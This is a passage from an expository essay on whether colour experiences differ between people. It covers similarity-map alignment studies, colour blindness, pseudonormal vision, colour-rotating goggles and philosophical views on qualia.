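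But the second eye only shows how the person's own colours relate to one another. Judd concedes that "the subjective life of each observer cannot be known to anyone else". He thinks it fairly safe to assume that people with normal vision see colours alike, because they respond to them alike. The matches cannot test this assumption.

Suppose that each of Locke's two men had one dichromatic eye, and that Judd was right about what such an eye sees. Both men would match the yellowish hue seen with that eye to a 575 nm light seen with the other, and both would call it yellow, even though one of them would experience blue with both eyes.

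## Comparing whole sets of colour-similarity judgments

Someone with one colour-blind eye can match the colours seen with that eye to those seen with the other, but nobody can match colours this way between two people's experiences. Experimenters can instead ask each person how alike various pairs of colours look and compare the two sets of answers. If red and green look nearly the same to one person and very different to another, their answers should differ, whatever either of them calls the colours.

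### Ranking names and ranking colours

In *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, Shepard and Cooper (1992) asked people to rank every pair of nine hues by similarity. Participants included people with normal colour vision, people with one of three types of colour blindness and people totally blind since birth. They ranked the hues by name alone in one version of the task and ranked the colours themselves in another.

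Multidimensional scaling of colour-blind people's similarity rankings produced the normal colour circle when they ranked colour names, but the circle collapsed along the red-green direction when they ranked the colours themselves. For people with normal vision, the circle was the same in both tasks.

The colour-blind participants evidently knew that red is closer to orange than to green, even though the red and green they were shown looked much alike to them. They could have learned this from how other people talk. One totally colour-blind participant, a rod monochromat, still ranked the colour names in a roughly normal way. The rankings of the totally blind participants all fell outside the normal range, but some overlapped with those of the colour-blind group. So a person can know a lot about how colours are related without seeing them, and any test that relies on colour words may measure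 this knowledge instead of how colours look to the person.

Replacing the words with coloured samples doesn't always solve the problem. In *Color naming and categorization in inherited color vision deficiencies*, Bonnardel (2006) had people sort 140 samples freely, then into no more than eight groups, and finally by eight basic colour names. Colour-blind people formed much the same categories as everyone else. The map produced from their naming was unusual, but it was compressed in the yellow-blue direction, whereas red-green colour blindness should compress it in the red-green direction. Bonnardel concluded that sorting and naming depend largely on learning and may reveal little about how the colours look to colour-blind people.

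### Matching two maps without labels

The usual way to compare two people's similarity ratings is to line them up colour by colour and calculate a correlation. This assumes that one person's experience of a red patch corresponds to the other's experience of the same patch, but whether it does is Locke's question. Unsupervised alignment avoids the assumption. A computer searches for the pairing of colours that makes the two sets of ratings agree best, without using the colour labels. The experimenter then checks whether it has paired red with red.

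Suppose Ann rates how different three colours look, from 0 for very similar to 7 for very different. She gives red and orange a 1, red and blue a 6, and orange and blue a 7. Ben rates the same pairs 2, 5 and 7. In the computer's data, Ben's red, orange and blue are labelled only X, Y and Z. There are six ways to pair his colours with Ann's, and the mismatch for each is the sum of the squared differences between their ratings.

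| Ben's colours paired with Ann's red, orange and blue | Ben's ratings, in the order of Ann's 1, 6 and 7 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 2, 5, 7 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Y, X, Z | 2, 7, 5 | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 |
| X, Z, Y | 5, 2, 7 | 16 + 16 + 0 = 32 |
| Z, X, Y | 5, 7, 2 | 16 + 1 + 25 = 42 |
| Y, Z, X | 7, 2, 5 | 36 + 16 + 4 = 56 |
| Z, Y, X | 7, 5, 2 | 36 + 1 + 25 = 62 |

The first pairing has the smallest mismatch, and it pairs all three colours correctly, so the matching rate is 100%.

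With 93 colours, the number of possible pairings has 145 digits, and no computer could try them all. Researchers use a method called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, which allows partial matches while it searches. Let $D_{ij}$ be the difference between colours $i$ and $j$ in one set of ratings, $D'_{kl}$ the difference between colours $k$ and $l$ in the other, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ the strength of the match between $i$ and $k$. The computer looks for the values of $\Gamma$ that minimise

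$$\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl} .$$

If every colour has exactly one partner, this cost is the one in the table multiplied by a constant. The search can stop at a mediocre answer, so researchers run it hundreds of times from different starting points and keep the result with the lowest cost.

### The 93-colour experiment

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, used this method on ratings they collected online. They analysed 426 people with normal colour vision and 257 with colour blindness, probably nearly all of the red-green kind. The colour-blind group started as 548 people who said they were colour-blind. The team excluded those who were inattentive or inconsistent, those who read the Ishihara plates too well, and those who seemed to be pretending because they failed plates that colour-blind people can read.

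Participants saw two coloured discs for a quarter of a second and rated on an eight-point scale how different the discs looked. The 93 colours give 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, but each participant rated at most 162. This is too few to map one person's colours, so the researchers pooled the ratings of 128 people to make each map. They then aligned the maps of two groups, and repeated each type of comparison with 20 different pairs of groups.

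| Groups compared | Correct colour was the best match | Correct colour was in the top three | Correct colour was in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and normal | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Normal and colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The colour-blind groups matched one another at least as well as the normal groups did, so careless ratings cannot explain why colour-blind and normal groups failed to match. Colour-blind and normal participants used slightly different scales, one from 0 to 7 and the other from −4 to 4 without a zero. This probably made little difference, since both scales have eight steps, but using the same scale would have been better.

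### Why similar maps can fail to align

In one of these comparisons, the normal and colour-blind groups' maps had a correlation of 0.66, which means the groups agreed fairly well about which pairs of colours looked alike and which looked different, but the method matched only one colour in 93 correctly.

A four-colour example shows how this can happen. Suppose Ann rates the difference between red and green as 7 and between yellow and blue as 6, and gives the other four pairs a 4. Carl, who is colour-blind, gives the same ratings except that he gives red and green a 5. Their ratings have a correlation of 0.81. Pairing each colour with itself gives a total squared difference of $(7-5)^2=4$. Pairing Carl's yellow and blue with Ann's red and green, and his red and green with her yellow and blue, gives only $(7-6)^2+(6-5)^2=2$. The computer therefore chooses the second pairing and gets all four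 colours wrong, although Ann and Carl rate only one pair of colours differently.

Two people's judgments can correlate highly because both rate opposite colours as very different and neighbouring colours as similar. Alignment also depends on the small differences that distinguish one opposite pair from another. In simulations by Kawakita and colleagues, some maps with a correlation of about 0.7 aligned almost perfectly, while others aligned no better than chance. The team thinks the real colour-blind and normal maps failed to align because reds and greens lie close together on the colour-blind map, even though the two maps have similar overall shapes.

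A matching rate near chance therefore doesn't mean that nearly every colour looks different to colour-blind people. The computer would still get all four colours wrong even if Carl's rating of red and green were only a fifth lower than Ann's, which is about the shrinkage that Boehm and colleagues found in anomalous trichromats' maps.

### Symmetrical maps and swapped colours

On Ann's four-colour map, red and green are each 4 away from both yellow and blue, so swapping red and green leaves every rating unchanged. The method therefore also could not distinguish Ann from someone whose reds and greens were swapped, even if she rated the same four colours again.

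Xu and Kanan (2026) show in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* that this limit applies to every map. If a rearrangement of the colours leaves all the differences the same, no amount of data or computing can rule it out. They consider nine strong hues spaced evenly around a circle, which the computer can rotate by any number of steps without changing the differences. Running the search 64 times as often barely changed the result, and adding more hues to the circle wouldn't help either. The remedy is to include colours that vary in strength and lightness as well as hue.

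The 93 colours vary in this way. On the scale that Xu and Kanan use, any pairing that badly misplaces at least half of them has a mismatch of at least 0.33, whereas for the nine hues the mismatch can be zero. People's ratings of the nine hues are also less symmetrical than a circle would be, and with enough attempts the computer recovered the correct pairing every time.

Suppose that, as in Locke's inverted spectrum, two men have the same colour experiences, except that the ones they get from violets and marigolds are swapped. Suppose also that each pair of experiences seems as similar to one man as to the other. The second man's ratings would then be the first man's with the colours rearranged, and alignment should pair one man's violet with the other's marigold. It would miss the swap only if the rearrangement left all the similarities unchanged. People's colour similarities seem too asymmetrical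 for most simple swaps to do this, so a good alignment between two individuals, with each colour paired with itself, would be evidence against such swaps.

### What the group averages hide

The 2025 experiment compared group averages rather than individuals, so its results for people with normal colour vision are less informative than they look. Two random samples of 128 people from the same population will have similar averages, however much the people vary. If one person in ten had rearranged colour experiences, each sample would include about 13 such people, and the two averages would probably still align. The matching rate of 51% mainly shows that the average map is reliable and not too symmetrical. Masafumi Oizumi, who co-led the research with Naotsugu Tsuchiya, accepts in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025) that the research "could not say anything about individual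 differences".

The colour-blind average may also be a poor guide to any one person, because it combines people with different types of deficiency. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that aligning individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person, or about eight hours at the pace of the online experiment. Collecting these ratings may be worthwhile, because an average would conceal reliable differences between people. Zimnicki and Rogers found such differences in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, where they had people compare 58 colours in sets of three and made a separate map for each person.

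### Colour maps from language models

In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, the same group (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could reproduce the human map. They gave the models pairs of colours as web colour codes and asked them to rate the similarity of each pair, as people had. GPT-4's map matched 91.4% of the colours on the map of people with normal colour vision, and GPT-3.5's matched 11.8%. A standard formula for colour differences matched only 4.3%, although its correlation with the human ratings was 0.71, close to GPT-4's 0.77. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) reports that Wickramanayaka and Oizumi later compared 16 neural networks with people and found that CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, came closest.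 Igali and Shamoi themselves compared 11 image models with a model of how people categorise colours, and the closest were two that had learned by filling in missing parts of pictures.

GPT-4's 91.4% came from a comparison with the average ratings of all 426 people, which are less noisy than those of the 128-person groups that matched at 51%. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 resembles people more closely than they resemble one another.

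These results show that a system can produce much of the human colour map without eyes. GPT-4 may have learned partly from images, but GPT-3.5 learned from text and still did far better than chance. People have also read and heard a great deal about colours, so their ratings could draw on that knowledge too. Shepard and Cooper's rod monochromat raises the same problem on a much smaller scale.

The colour-blind groups did not match the normal ones, which is some evidence against this explanation. Colour-blind people know the same colour words as everyone else, and in 1992 their rankings of the names gave the normal circle. In the 93-colour experiment they saw unlabelled discs, and their map was different. But they might have silently named each disc and then rated the names. Someone who mistook a dark green for brown would then give unusual ratings, even if all the ratings came from knowledge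 of words.

Children could help separate the two explanations, since they have had less time to learn how adults talk about colour. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Moriguchi, Tsuchiya and others found that young children's colour maps are similar to adults'. This suggests that people don't need decades of talking about colours to acquire the normal map, although many young children already know the basic colour words.

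### Whether the same structure means the same experience

Kawakita and colleagues conjecture that if two people's maps do not match, their colour experiences must differ. But they do not treat a successful alignment as sufficient for the experiences to be the same.

Even this claim is too strong if "maps" means maps made from ratings. Two people could have the same experiences and still rate them differently because one gives more weight to hue and the other to lightness. The team warns that the ratings may also reflect concepts and other knowledge, and so only approximate the structure of experience.

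Keith Allen, who led the York interviews, responds to new research by Tsuchiya, Oizumi and colleagues in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. New Scientist had called the research "the strongest evidence yet" that people share the same colour experiences. Allen's description fits the 93-colour experiment, though he may mean a later one by the same group. He objects to the hypothesis, which he attributes to the researchers, that two people whose experiences have the same overall structure have identical experiences. The 2025 paper explicitly stops short of this claim, so his objection applies more to the press coverage than to the paper.

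Allen argues that two different sets of experiences could have the same relations within them. Locke's second man might have an entirely different set of experiences with the same pattern of similarities, rather than the first man's experiences rearranged. Alignment would then pair every colour with itself, and no further ratings would reveal the difference. In 1999, Stephen Palmer made the same point about behavioural evidence of any kind.

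Allen also points out that language models can produce a matching structure, which doesn't show that they have colour experiences. Kawakita and colleagues say the same. This is a good argument against treating a matching structure as proof of consciousness. It is weaker against the claim that people have the same colour experiences, because we already assume that other people are conscious, and structure might still determine which colour experiences they have.

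The main disagreement is over whether the structure of a person's experiences determines what those experiences are like. Some philosophers hold that an experience of red is nothing more than its relations to other experiences. If so, two people whose experiences have exactly the same structure have the same experiences, and Locke's second man could not have different experiences with the same pattern. Others think that an experience of red also has a quality of its own, which could vary while its relations stayed fixed. Similarity ratings can't decide between these views, because both predict the same ratings.

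The first view has an awkward consequence, which Allen's article also raises. If each colour is defined by its relations to all the others, a difference in any of those relations changes every colour, so someone who confuses reds with greens would not see blue as other people do either. The colour-blind groups' matching rate of 3.8% doesn't support this, because the computer can fail to match two people's blues even when they disagree only about red and green, as it did with Carl and Ann.

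## What a difference in discrimination shows about experience

The experiments on cones, lights and glasses don't show that every difference in experience makes a functional difference that a good enough test would reveal. Researchers learn how things look to people only through what those people do, so they could never find a difference in experience that had no effect on behaviour. The experiments also don't show that every functional difference reflects a difference in experience. Someone who fails a colour test isn't necessarily missing an experience that other people have, because he may fail only because his eyes don't supply the information he needs to pass.

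### The cases side by side

| Case | What varied | What researchers measured | Ability | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and deuteranomalous people, Rayleigh match | Cones | Mixtures accepted | Different | Different, since each group sees matches that the other doesn't |
| The same groups, painted disks | Cones | Ratings of difference | Better in some deuteranomalous people | Different |
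| Women with a fourth cone type | Cones | Choice of the odd flash, disk ratings | Ordinary in 17 of 18 | Unusual in a few at most |
| Normal people and anomalous trichromats | Cones | Thresholds, hue descriptions | Thresholds about six times normal | Red-green hues about two-thirds of normal strength |
| Normal people with a Variantor filter | Light | Tests, naming, sorting | Much worse | Not measured |
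| Colour-blind people with EnChroma glasses | Light | Tests, interviews | Little overall change | More colourful for 16 of 17 |
| Anomalous trichromats after 11 days with the glasses | Time | Choices between striped patches | Different choices, thresholds unknown | More vivid for six of seven |
| One colour-blind eye and one normal eye | Cones | Matches between the eyes | Different | Different |

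Differences in cones, colour discrimination and colour appearance occurred together in the Rayleigh match, with the painted disks and between one person's two eyes. In other cases they corresponded only partly. Most women with a fourth cone type showed no measurable improvement in discrimination, and anomalous trichromats describe reds and greens as much less faded than one would expect from their discrimination thresholds.

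No row contains a difference in experience without a functional effect, and none could, because every entry in the last column comes from something people did, such as rating a pair of disks, pressing a button or describing a bluebell. If the colours someone experienced had changed without affecting anything they did, the researchers would have recorded no change.

A narrower claim, that every difference in experience affects a person's score on a colour vision test, is probably false. Two people can pick different wavelengths as pure green and both pass every clinical test. Most of the York participants said colours looked stronger through the glasses, but nobody who had failed the Ishihara test passed it while wearing them.

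The claim that every functional difference reflects a difference in experience fails more simply. Suppose two men are equally colour-blind, but one has learned that the darker caps in a test are usually the red ones. He will name the caps better, although they look the same to both men. (The lights that match for the cones but not for melanopsin would be a neater counterexample if viewers really could not tell them apart, but many probably could.)

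The claim is more plausible for discrimination alone. If one person reliably tells two lights apart by colour and another reliably can't, the lights almost certainly look different to the first person and alike to the second. But this conclusion covers only that pair of lights, and we can't infer from it which colours either person sees or whether the second has ever seen red.

### Lost information and lost experience

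A camera with only two kinds of colour sensor would fail the Ishihara test because its sensors respond alike to the number and the background. Nobody would conclude from this that it lacked the experience of red. A dichromat's failure can be explained in the same way, by his missing cone type. That loss deprives him of information and may also deprive him of an experience, so his failure can't show what the experience contributes.

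To separate the two, an experimenter would need people who have one without the other:

| | Can experience red and green | Cannot experience red and green |
|---|---|---|
| **Eyes receive red-green information** | People with normal vision | No known case |
| **Eyes receive little or none** | People with normal vision wearing a Variantor filter; perhaps some colour-blind synaesthetes | Dichromats, if they see only yellows, blues and greys |

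Dichromats differ from people with normal vision in both information and capacity. The Variantor experiment comes closer to changing only the information, since a filter doesn't alter the wearer's brain. People with normal vision who wore the filter sorted the game pieces almost as slowly as protanopes did. Lost information alone can therefore account for nearly all of the protanopes' slowness, which leaves little for a missing capacity to explain.

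Even this doesn't show that experience makes no functional difference. The wearers could still have experienced red in other circumstances, but the pieces in front of them had probably stopped looking red. A filter that removes the information also removes any experience that depends on it. The informative case would be someone whose eyes and brain distinguish red from green normally but who has no experience of either colour. None of these experiments included such a person.

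An online discussion about whether some people lack certain experiences shows how easily differences in discrimination get confused with differences in experience. The writer who started it gave colour blindness as an example of missing qualia (the felt qualities of experience) and said that tests such as the Ishihara plates demonstrate the deficiency objectively. A red-green colour-blind reader objected that red and green look quite distinct to him. He is often unsure whether a thin line is red or green, but this is not like seeing a single colour that other people split in two.

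The same reader described seeing the word "green" printed in red on a screen. The letters looked bright green from a distance and red when he leaned in. In between, parts of each letter flipped from one colour to the other. Broackes can similarly see a jacket as either red or green. The reader's description is hard to explain if he has no experience of either colour. But he didn't say how severe his deficiency is. If he is an anomalous trichromat, like most colour-blind men, we would expect him to have some experience of red and green.

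Both writers could be right about their own point. The plates show objectively that a person cannot pick out certain numbers, but not why. The reader's account suggests that an unreliable signal can leave someone with the full range of experiences but no reliable way to tell which one fits the object.

Another participant, who had learned to see depth with two eyes, compared this with depth perception. For this participant, the experience of depth came with the ability. But some people who score equally well on depth tests reportedly say they have no such experience. If they are right, people with equal ability can have different experiences. The participant allowed that the two groups might only be describing the same experience differently.

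### What behaviour can reveal

Palmer, in *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, argues that behaviour can show how a person's colour experiences relate to one another, but not what the experiences are like in themselves. He proposed this limit in 1999 and calls it the isomorphism constraint. An isomorphism is a one-to-one pairing that preserves relations. Let $d_1(a,b)$ be how different experiences $a$ and $b$ seem to one person, and let $f$ pair each of that person's experiences with the one that the same object produces in someone else. The pairing preserves similarity if

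$$d_1(a,b)=d_2\big(f(a),f(b)\big)$$

for every $a$ and $b$. Both people will then give the same answer to any question about which colours look more alike, whatever $f$ does to the experiences themselves. This is also why a good alignment between two people's colour maps doesn't settle whether they see the same colours.

In a projective plane, any two points lie on exactly one line, and any two lines meet at exactly one point. If you exchange the words "point" and "line" throughout the theory, every theorem remains true. The axioms therefore do not determine which things are the points. Palmer thinks that behaviour likewise does not determine which colour experiences someone has.

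Similarity is not the only relation that an experimenter can measure. Orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, while one shade of red looks unmixed, and some colours look lighter than others. Each further relation rules out some of the ways in which two people's colours could differ by a swap:

| Relations measured | Swaps that would still escape |
|---|---|
| Similarity of hues arranged in a circle | Any rotation of the circle, or any reflection across its centre |
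| Also which hues look unmixed | Seven |
| Also lightness and strength of colour | Three: red with green; blue with yellow and black with white; or all of these together |

For example, someone who saw the rainbow in reverse would have the experience of unmixed red when she looked at purple things. She would then insist that purple is a pure colour and that red is a mixture, which would give her away. (Palmer counts eight swaps in the middle row, but one of them is a full turn of the circle, which changes nothing.)

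Palmer concludes that people with normal vision and protanopes certainly have different colour experiences, since the relations among their colours differ, but that two people with normal vision may or may not. This is right, because tests can show that experiences differ but can never quite show that they are the same. "Different" is a weak conclusion here, though, because all the main views of what dichromats see, from the reduced palette to alien colours, agree that reds and greens that look different to other people can look alike to a dichromat.

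He also points out that a person's whole colour space might be smaller. If all her colours looked half as vivid but she could notice differences half as large, she would discriminate as well as anyone else, so measuring her thresholds alone could not reveal the difference.

### Whether a swap would show

The usual reply to Locke is that colour space is too asymmetrical for a swap to go unnoticed. A strong yellow is much lighter than a strong blue. If the two were swapped for someone, a blueberry would look lighter to her than a lemon, and she would say so.

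The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people can distinguish more hues between red and blue than between green and yellow. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that they can distinguish 20 hues in the first range and 15 in the second. A person whose hues were all exchanged with their opposites would have only 15 different experiences for the 20 purples. She would confuse some purples that other people can tell apart, and an ordinary test like the 100 Hue could reveal this confusion.

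An exchange of red and green alone is harder to detect, because strong reds and strong greens are fairly similar in lightness. But Ross, in *Spectrum Inversion*, describes Broackes's argument that they differ enough to make the exchange detectable. Hiding it would also require exchanging black and white, which Broackes thinks people would notice too.

Colour names may also reveal that a person's reds and greens are swapped. English has basic words for orange and purple, but not for yellow-green or blue-green, and it has "pink" for light red but no such word for light green. If these words follow natural divisions in experience, a person with the swap should find the vocabulary odd, because two similar-looking colours would have separate names while two very different-looking ones shared one. Palmer, who makes this argument, doubts that the test would work in practice, because a lifetime of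 using the ordinary words might make them seem natural.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia*, calling a swap detectable means only that the two people would differ in some disposition, such as how they would sort certain colour chips. The difference might be too slight for anyone to find, especially since people with normal vision already differ in their pure greens and Rayleigh matches.

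Some philosophers reply that human colour space is irrelevant. Sydney Shoemaker suggests considering a creature that sees only black, white and greys, whose experiences could be swapped without changing how similar they are to one another. Ned Block imagines people much like us whose colour space is symmetrical. He argues that if their experiences could be swapped without any difference in causal role, functionalism would be false of them, and it would be strange for it to be true only of us. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon answer that no such people are possible, because any space of experienced qualities must be asymmetrical. Findings from colour science about the shape of human colour space can hardly establish the shape of every possible one.

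The lopsidedness argument also requires that the two people have the same set of experiences and differ only in what produces them. It works against Locke's case, in which a violet gives one person the experience that a marigold gives another, but not against a case in which the second person's experiences are entirely different but related to one another in the same lopsided way.

### Exchanging the pigments

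For a time, vision scientists took seriously the idea that some men have red and green swapped. On one account of red-green dichromacy, the dichromat has all his cones, but two types contain the same pigment. A protanope has M pigment in his L cones, and a deuteranope has L pigment in his M cones. A man who inherited both changes would have pseudonormal vision, with three working pigments but the L and M pigments swapped.

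Suppose the brain codes red against green by subtracting the response of the M cones from that of the L cones. The red light in the Rayleigh calculation produces responses of 0.96 in L pigment and 0.06 in M pigment, so the difference is +0.90 in an ordinary eye and −0.90 in a pseudonormal one. If a positive difference normally produces an experience of red and a negative one an experience of green, a ripe tomato should look green to a pseudonormal man.

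Nida-Rümelin's *Pseudonormal Vision* (1996) cites Thomas Piantanida's 1974 estimate that about 14 men in 10,000 have the condition. The figure is probably too high even on its own assumptions. If the two changes occurred independently, the chance of having both would be the product of their frequencies. With the frequencies in the earlier table of deficiencies, 1% for protanopia and 1.5% for deuteranopia, that is 1.5 men in 10,000.

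Including the anomalous forms raises the two frequencies to 2% and 6.5%, and their product to 13 in 10,000, close to Piantanida's estimate. But a man with one pigment that is only shifted wouldn't have fully exchanged pigments. Multiplying the frequencies also assumes that the two conditions are independent, which is doubtful because a man's L and M genes are next to each other on his single X chromosome.

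Such a man would pass the standard tests. His Rayleigh match would be normal, because exchanging the pigments only reverses the order of the two equations and leaves the solution at $R=11.5$ and $G=0.42$. He would read the Ishihara plates and arrange the caps correctly, because a difference of −0.90 is as easy to detect as one of +0.90. He would also call tomatoes red, because he learned the word from examples such as tomatoes.

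If anything revealed that he was pseudonormal, it would probably be brightness. Most people have more L cones than M cones, so exchanging the pigments would give him an unusually large share of M pigment, which hardly responds to deep red. Reds might therefore look rather dim to him. But the ratio of L to M cones varies a great deal among people with normal vision, so seeing reds as dim would not identify him as pseudonormal.

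Nobody has found such a man. Palmer says that if pseudonormal people exist, this failure shows that the exchange is undetectable or very hard to detect. But we would equally expect to find nobody if they don't exist, and the *Stanford Encyclopedia*'s notes say that actual cases now seem unlikely. One reason for doubt is that L and M cones seem to be alike apart from their pigment, so a cone that contains M pigment may simply be an M cone, in which case the two types could not exchange pigments.

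A confirmed case would also need interpreting. The brain of a pseudonormal man would have received these signals from birth, and it might have learned to process them as other brains process the usual ones. Ross identifies a deeper assumption, that what an experience is like depends only on what happens inside the person. Some philosophers hold that it also depends on the properties of the things seen. On their view, a tomato might look red to the pseudonormal man because its surface is the same whoever looks at it, even though his nerves send unusual signals about it. A genetic test that found the pigments would not show which view is correct.

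Nida-Rümelin's main point doesn't require any actual cases. She argues that a philosophical theory has a problem if it rules out as incoherent a hypothesis that colour scientists take seriously. She offers this only as a presumption, and it is a reasonable one, but scientists can also take a muddled idea seriously. Whether someone has the pigments is a question for genetics, but the claim that this person would see green where others see red adds the assumption that Ross describes.

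### Six days with rotated colours

Changing how colours look to one person avoids some of these problems, because the person can compare how things look now with how they looked before. In Block's version of this common thought experiment, described by Ross, surgeons swap how red and green look to you. At first, strawberries look green to you. Over the years you learn to call them red without thinking, though you still remember that they used to look different. Then you lose that memory. You now speak and act as you did before the operation, yet strawberries seemingly still look green to you.

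Grush, Jaswal and colleagues, in *Visual Adaptation to a Remapped Spectrum*, used goggles to carry out the early part of this story. A camera on a bicycle helmet sent its picture to a laptop, which rotated every hue 120° around the colour circle and showed the result on two small screens in front of the eyes. Red things looked blue, green things looked red and blue things looked green. The only two participants, RG and JK, were members of the research team. RG wore the goggles for several hours a day for a week, and JK wore them continuously for six days, sleeping in a blindfold and showering in the dark.

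Unlike colour blindness, the rotation preserved most colour distinctions, because things that differed in hue to the camera still differed in hue on the screens. But some differences must have shrunk. If the software simply swapped the screen's red, green and blue channels, a yellow 93% as bright as white would have become a magenta 28% as bright as white. The goggles also narrowed the men's field of view and removed the depth perception that comes from having two eyes.

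The men first lost colour constancy, the ability to see a thing as the same colour in different lighting. When RG switched on his office light, everything changed hue, and a wooden block seemed to change colour as he turned it. These changes stopped for both men within a few days. When JK took the goggles off, he had lost constancy for ordinary colours, and he spent several minutes switching a light on and off to watch the room change. His constancy returned within hours.

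The colours themselves did not return to normal. Stop signs looked blue, the sky green and broccoli red until the end. Both men soon learned to pick up a named block quickly, but they said it still felt like translating. A test of whether JK had begun to connect colour words directly with the new appearances found no significant effect.

Their reactions to colours changed unevenly. The men rated how appealing food looked in photographs, and how attractive women looked, before, during and after the rotation. They wore the goggles every time, with the colours unrotated before and after, to separate the effects of the rotation from those of the camera and screens. The table gives average ratings in standard deviations above or below each man's original average.

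| Photographs | Before | First wearing | After adapting | Normal colours again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appealing dishes | 1.06 | −2.06 | −0.41 | 0.60 |
| Unappealing dishes | −1.23 | −2.12 | −1.06 | −0.31 |
| Attractive women | 1.07 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Less attractive women | −1.49 | −1.30 | −1.44 | −1.50 |

The appealing dishes immediately lost all their appeal and later regained about half of it. JK wrote that spinach looked "a glossy, poisonous red". He could still tell spinach from lettuce, so the change in appearance had a large functional effect while leaving most of his discrimination intact. But the effect depended on his history. A person born with the same rotation would have grown up eating spinach that looked red and would have no reason to find it disgusting.

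The colours JK expected objects to have may also have begun to change. When people adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey, they usually make it slightly blue, apparently because the blue cancels the yellow they expect. Before the rotation, JK's settings were off by an average of 3.5% in the direction opposite to the object's usual colour. Afterwards, they were off by 0.5%. The change extended to objects he hadn't seen while wearing the goggles, such as fire engines. But the broccoli picture gave odd results from the start, and this finding comes from one man.

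Twice near the end, everything suddenly looked normal to JK, and he panicked because he thought the equipment had stopped rotating the colours. Each time he checked his hands, saw that they were purple and calmed down. The colours had apparently not changed back, but they no longer seemed strange, and he had to think to know the difference. This is a small step towards the stage in Block's story at which you forget that strawberries ever looked different.

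Grush and colleagues call their results preliminary. Both men knew what the experiment was about, there was no separate comparison group, and six days is a short time to change a lifetime's experience of tomatoes as red. The restored constancy and JK's switching of the lights are still fairly convincing, because people are unlikely to imagine either effect in such detail, but the claim that tomatoes never stopped looking blue depends entirely on the two men's descriptions.

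### Three philosophical readings

For a functionalist, any difference in experience is a difference in causal role. The cases in the table fit this view. Whenever people reported a change in appearance, they also rated, chose, described or reacted differently. Where a woman's extra cone had no effect on anything she did, there was no sign that it changed what she saw. On this view, JK had begun to adapt. His colour constancy had returned, his appetite was recovering and his surroundings no longer seemed strange. More time might have restored the rest of the causal role, and made tomatoes look red to him again.

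Functionalism runs into difficulty when it has to say which causes and effects define an experience. If seeing red is being in the state that red things normally cause, and that makes people pick up red blocks when asked, then JK came close to seeing red while tomatoes still looked blue to him. The functionalist can add that JK was translating and remembered how tomatoes used to look. But if every remark about a difference in appearance counts as part of the functional role, no report could conflict with functionalism.

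Some functionalists respond by including only relations inside the head. According to Ross, Austen Clark explains each colour experience by its similarities to the others, as psychophysics and neuroscience describe them. Critics object that this explains the relations but not the individual colours, which might be swapped while the relations stayed the same. Shoemaker accepts the objection. He explains similarity functionally but identifies each particular quality with a state of the nervous system.

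Others deny that anything remains to be explained. Liu (2024) argues in *Hole Argument and Inverted Qualia* that qualia do not exist beyond their place in the structure. Rapaport (2022) compares red to the number 3 in *A Role for Qualia*. Different sets can serve as 3 in arithmetic, and different physical states might serve as red in different minds. The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because nobody thinks there is something it is like to be the set that serves as 3.

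Someone who believes in non-functional qualia takes the same table to record only relations between colours. On this view, the tests show which colours look alike to a person and how strongly they differ, but any colour experiences with those relations would fit the results. JK's case illustrates this best, because much of his behaviour recovered while, by his account, the colours stayed rotated.

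But JK's account is itself behaviour. Any observation that seems to reveal a quality beyond its role does so through some effect, so no observation can supply the evidence this reading needs. Its defenders therefore rely on a thought experiment in which two people's colour experiences have identical causal roles but different qualities, and argue that the description contains no contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this doesn't show that such a case is possible. Gold with an atomic number other than 79 is impossible, yet the idea of it contains no obvious contradiction, because nobody could work out gold's atomic number by thought alone.

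According to the encyclopedia, the argument would not need colours if the inference were sound. It would be simpler to imagine a being with the same causal roles but no experience, which philosophers call a zombie. Facts about cones and filters would then be irrelevant.

Epiphenomenalists hold that the brain produces experiences but that experiences have no effects. This goes further than saying that experiences have a nature beyond their functional role. Block and Shoemaker, for example, take colour qualities to be states of the nervous system, which can affect behaviour. The information confound is easiest for epiphenomenalists to accommodate, because light, pigments and nerve signals explain every score in the table without assuming that the experience of red has any effect.

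The epiphenomenalist has more trouble with the last column of the table. If experiences have no effects, the look of the bluebells didn't cause the York participants to say "purple", and the blue look of the tomatoes played no part in what JK told his colleagues. The epiphenomenalist can reply that one brain state causes both the experience and the report, so the two still occur together. But he has to assume this, because any check would use another report.

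*P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers a zombie whose brain represents red by a simple code that it cannot break down. Asked about red, the zombie would say that it has a quality that can't be described, just as people do. The essay suggests that this helps epiphenomenalism, since it explains such talk without appealing to experience. But it also makes such talk less useful as evidence of experience, which is a problem even for an epiphenomenalist who relies on it to say what colour-blind people see.

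Rosenthal (2023), in *Qualities and Consciousness*, rejects the assumption behind both problems, that we know about mental qualities only through our own consciousness of them. He argues that we can also know about them reliably from the outside. Colour science gives him some support, since we do seem to learn how things look from thresholds, matches and similarity ratings. Palmer would say that we learn only about relations this way, so the disagreement is again about whether there is anything else to know.

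### A longer experiment on one person

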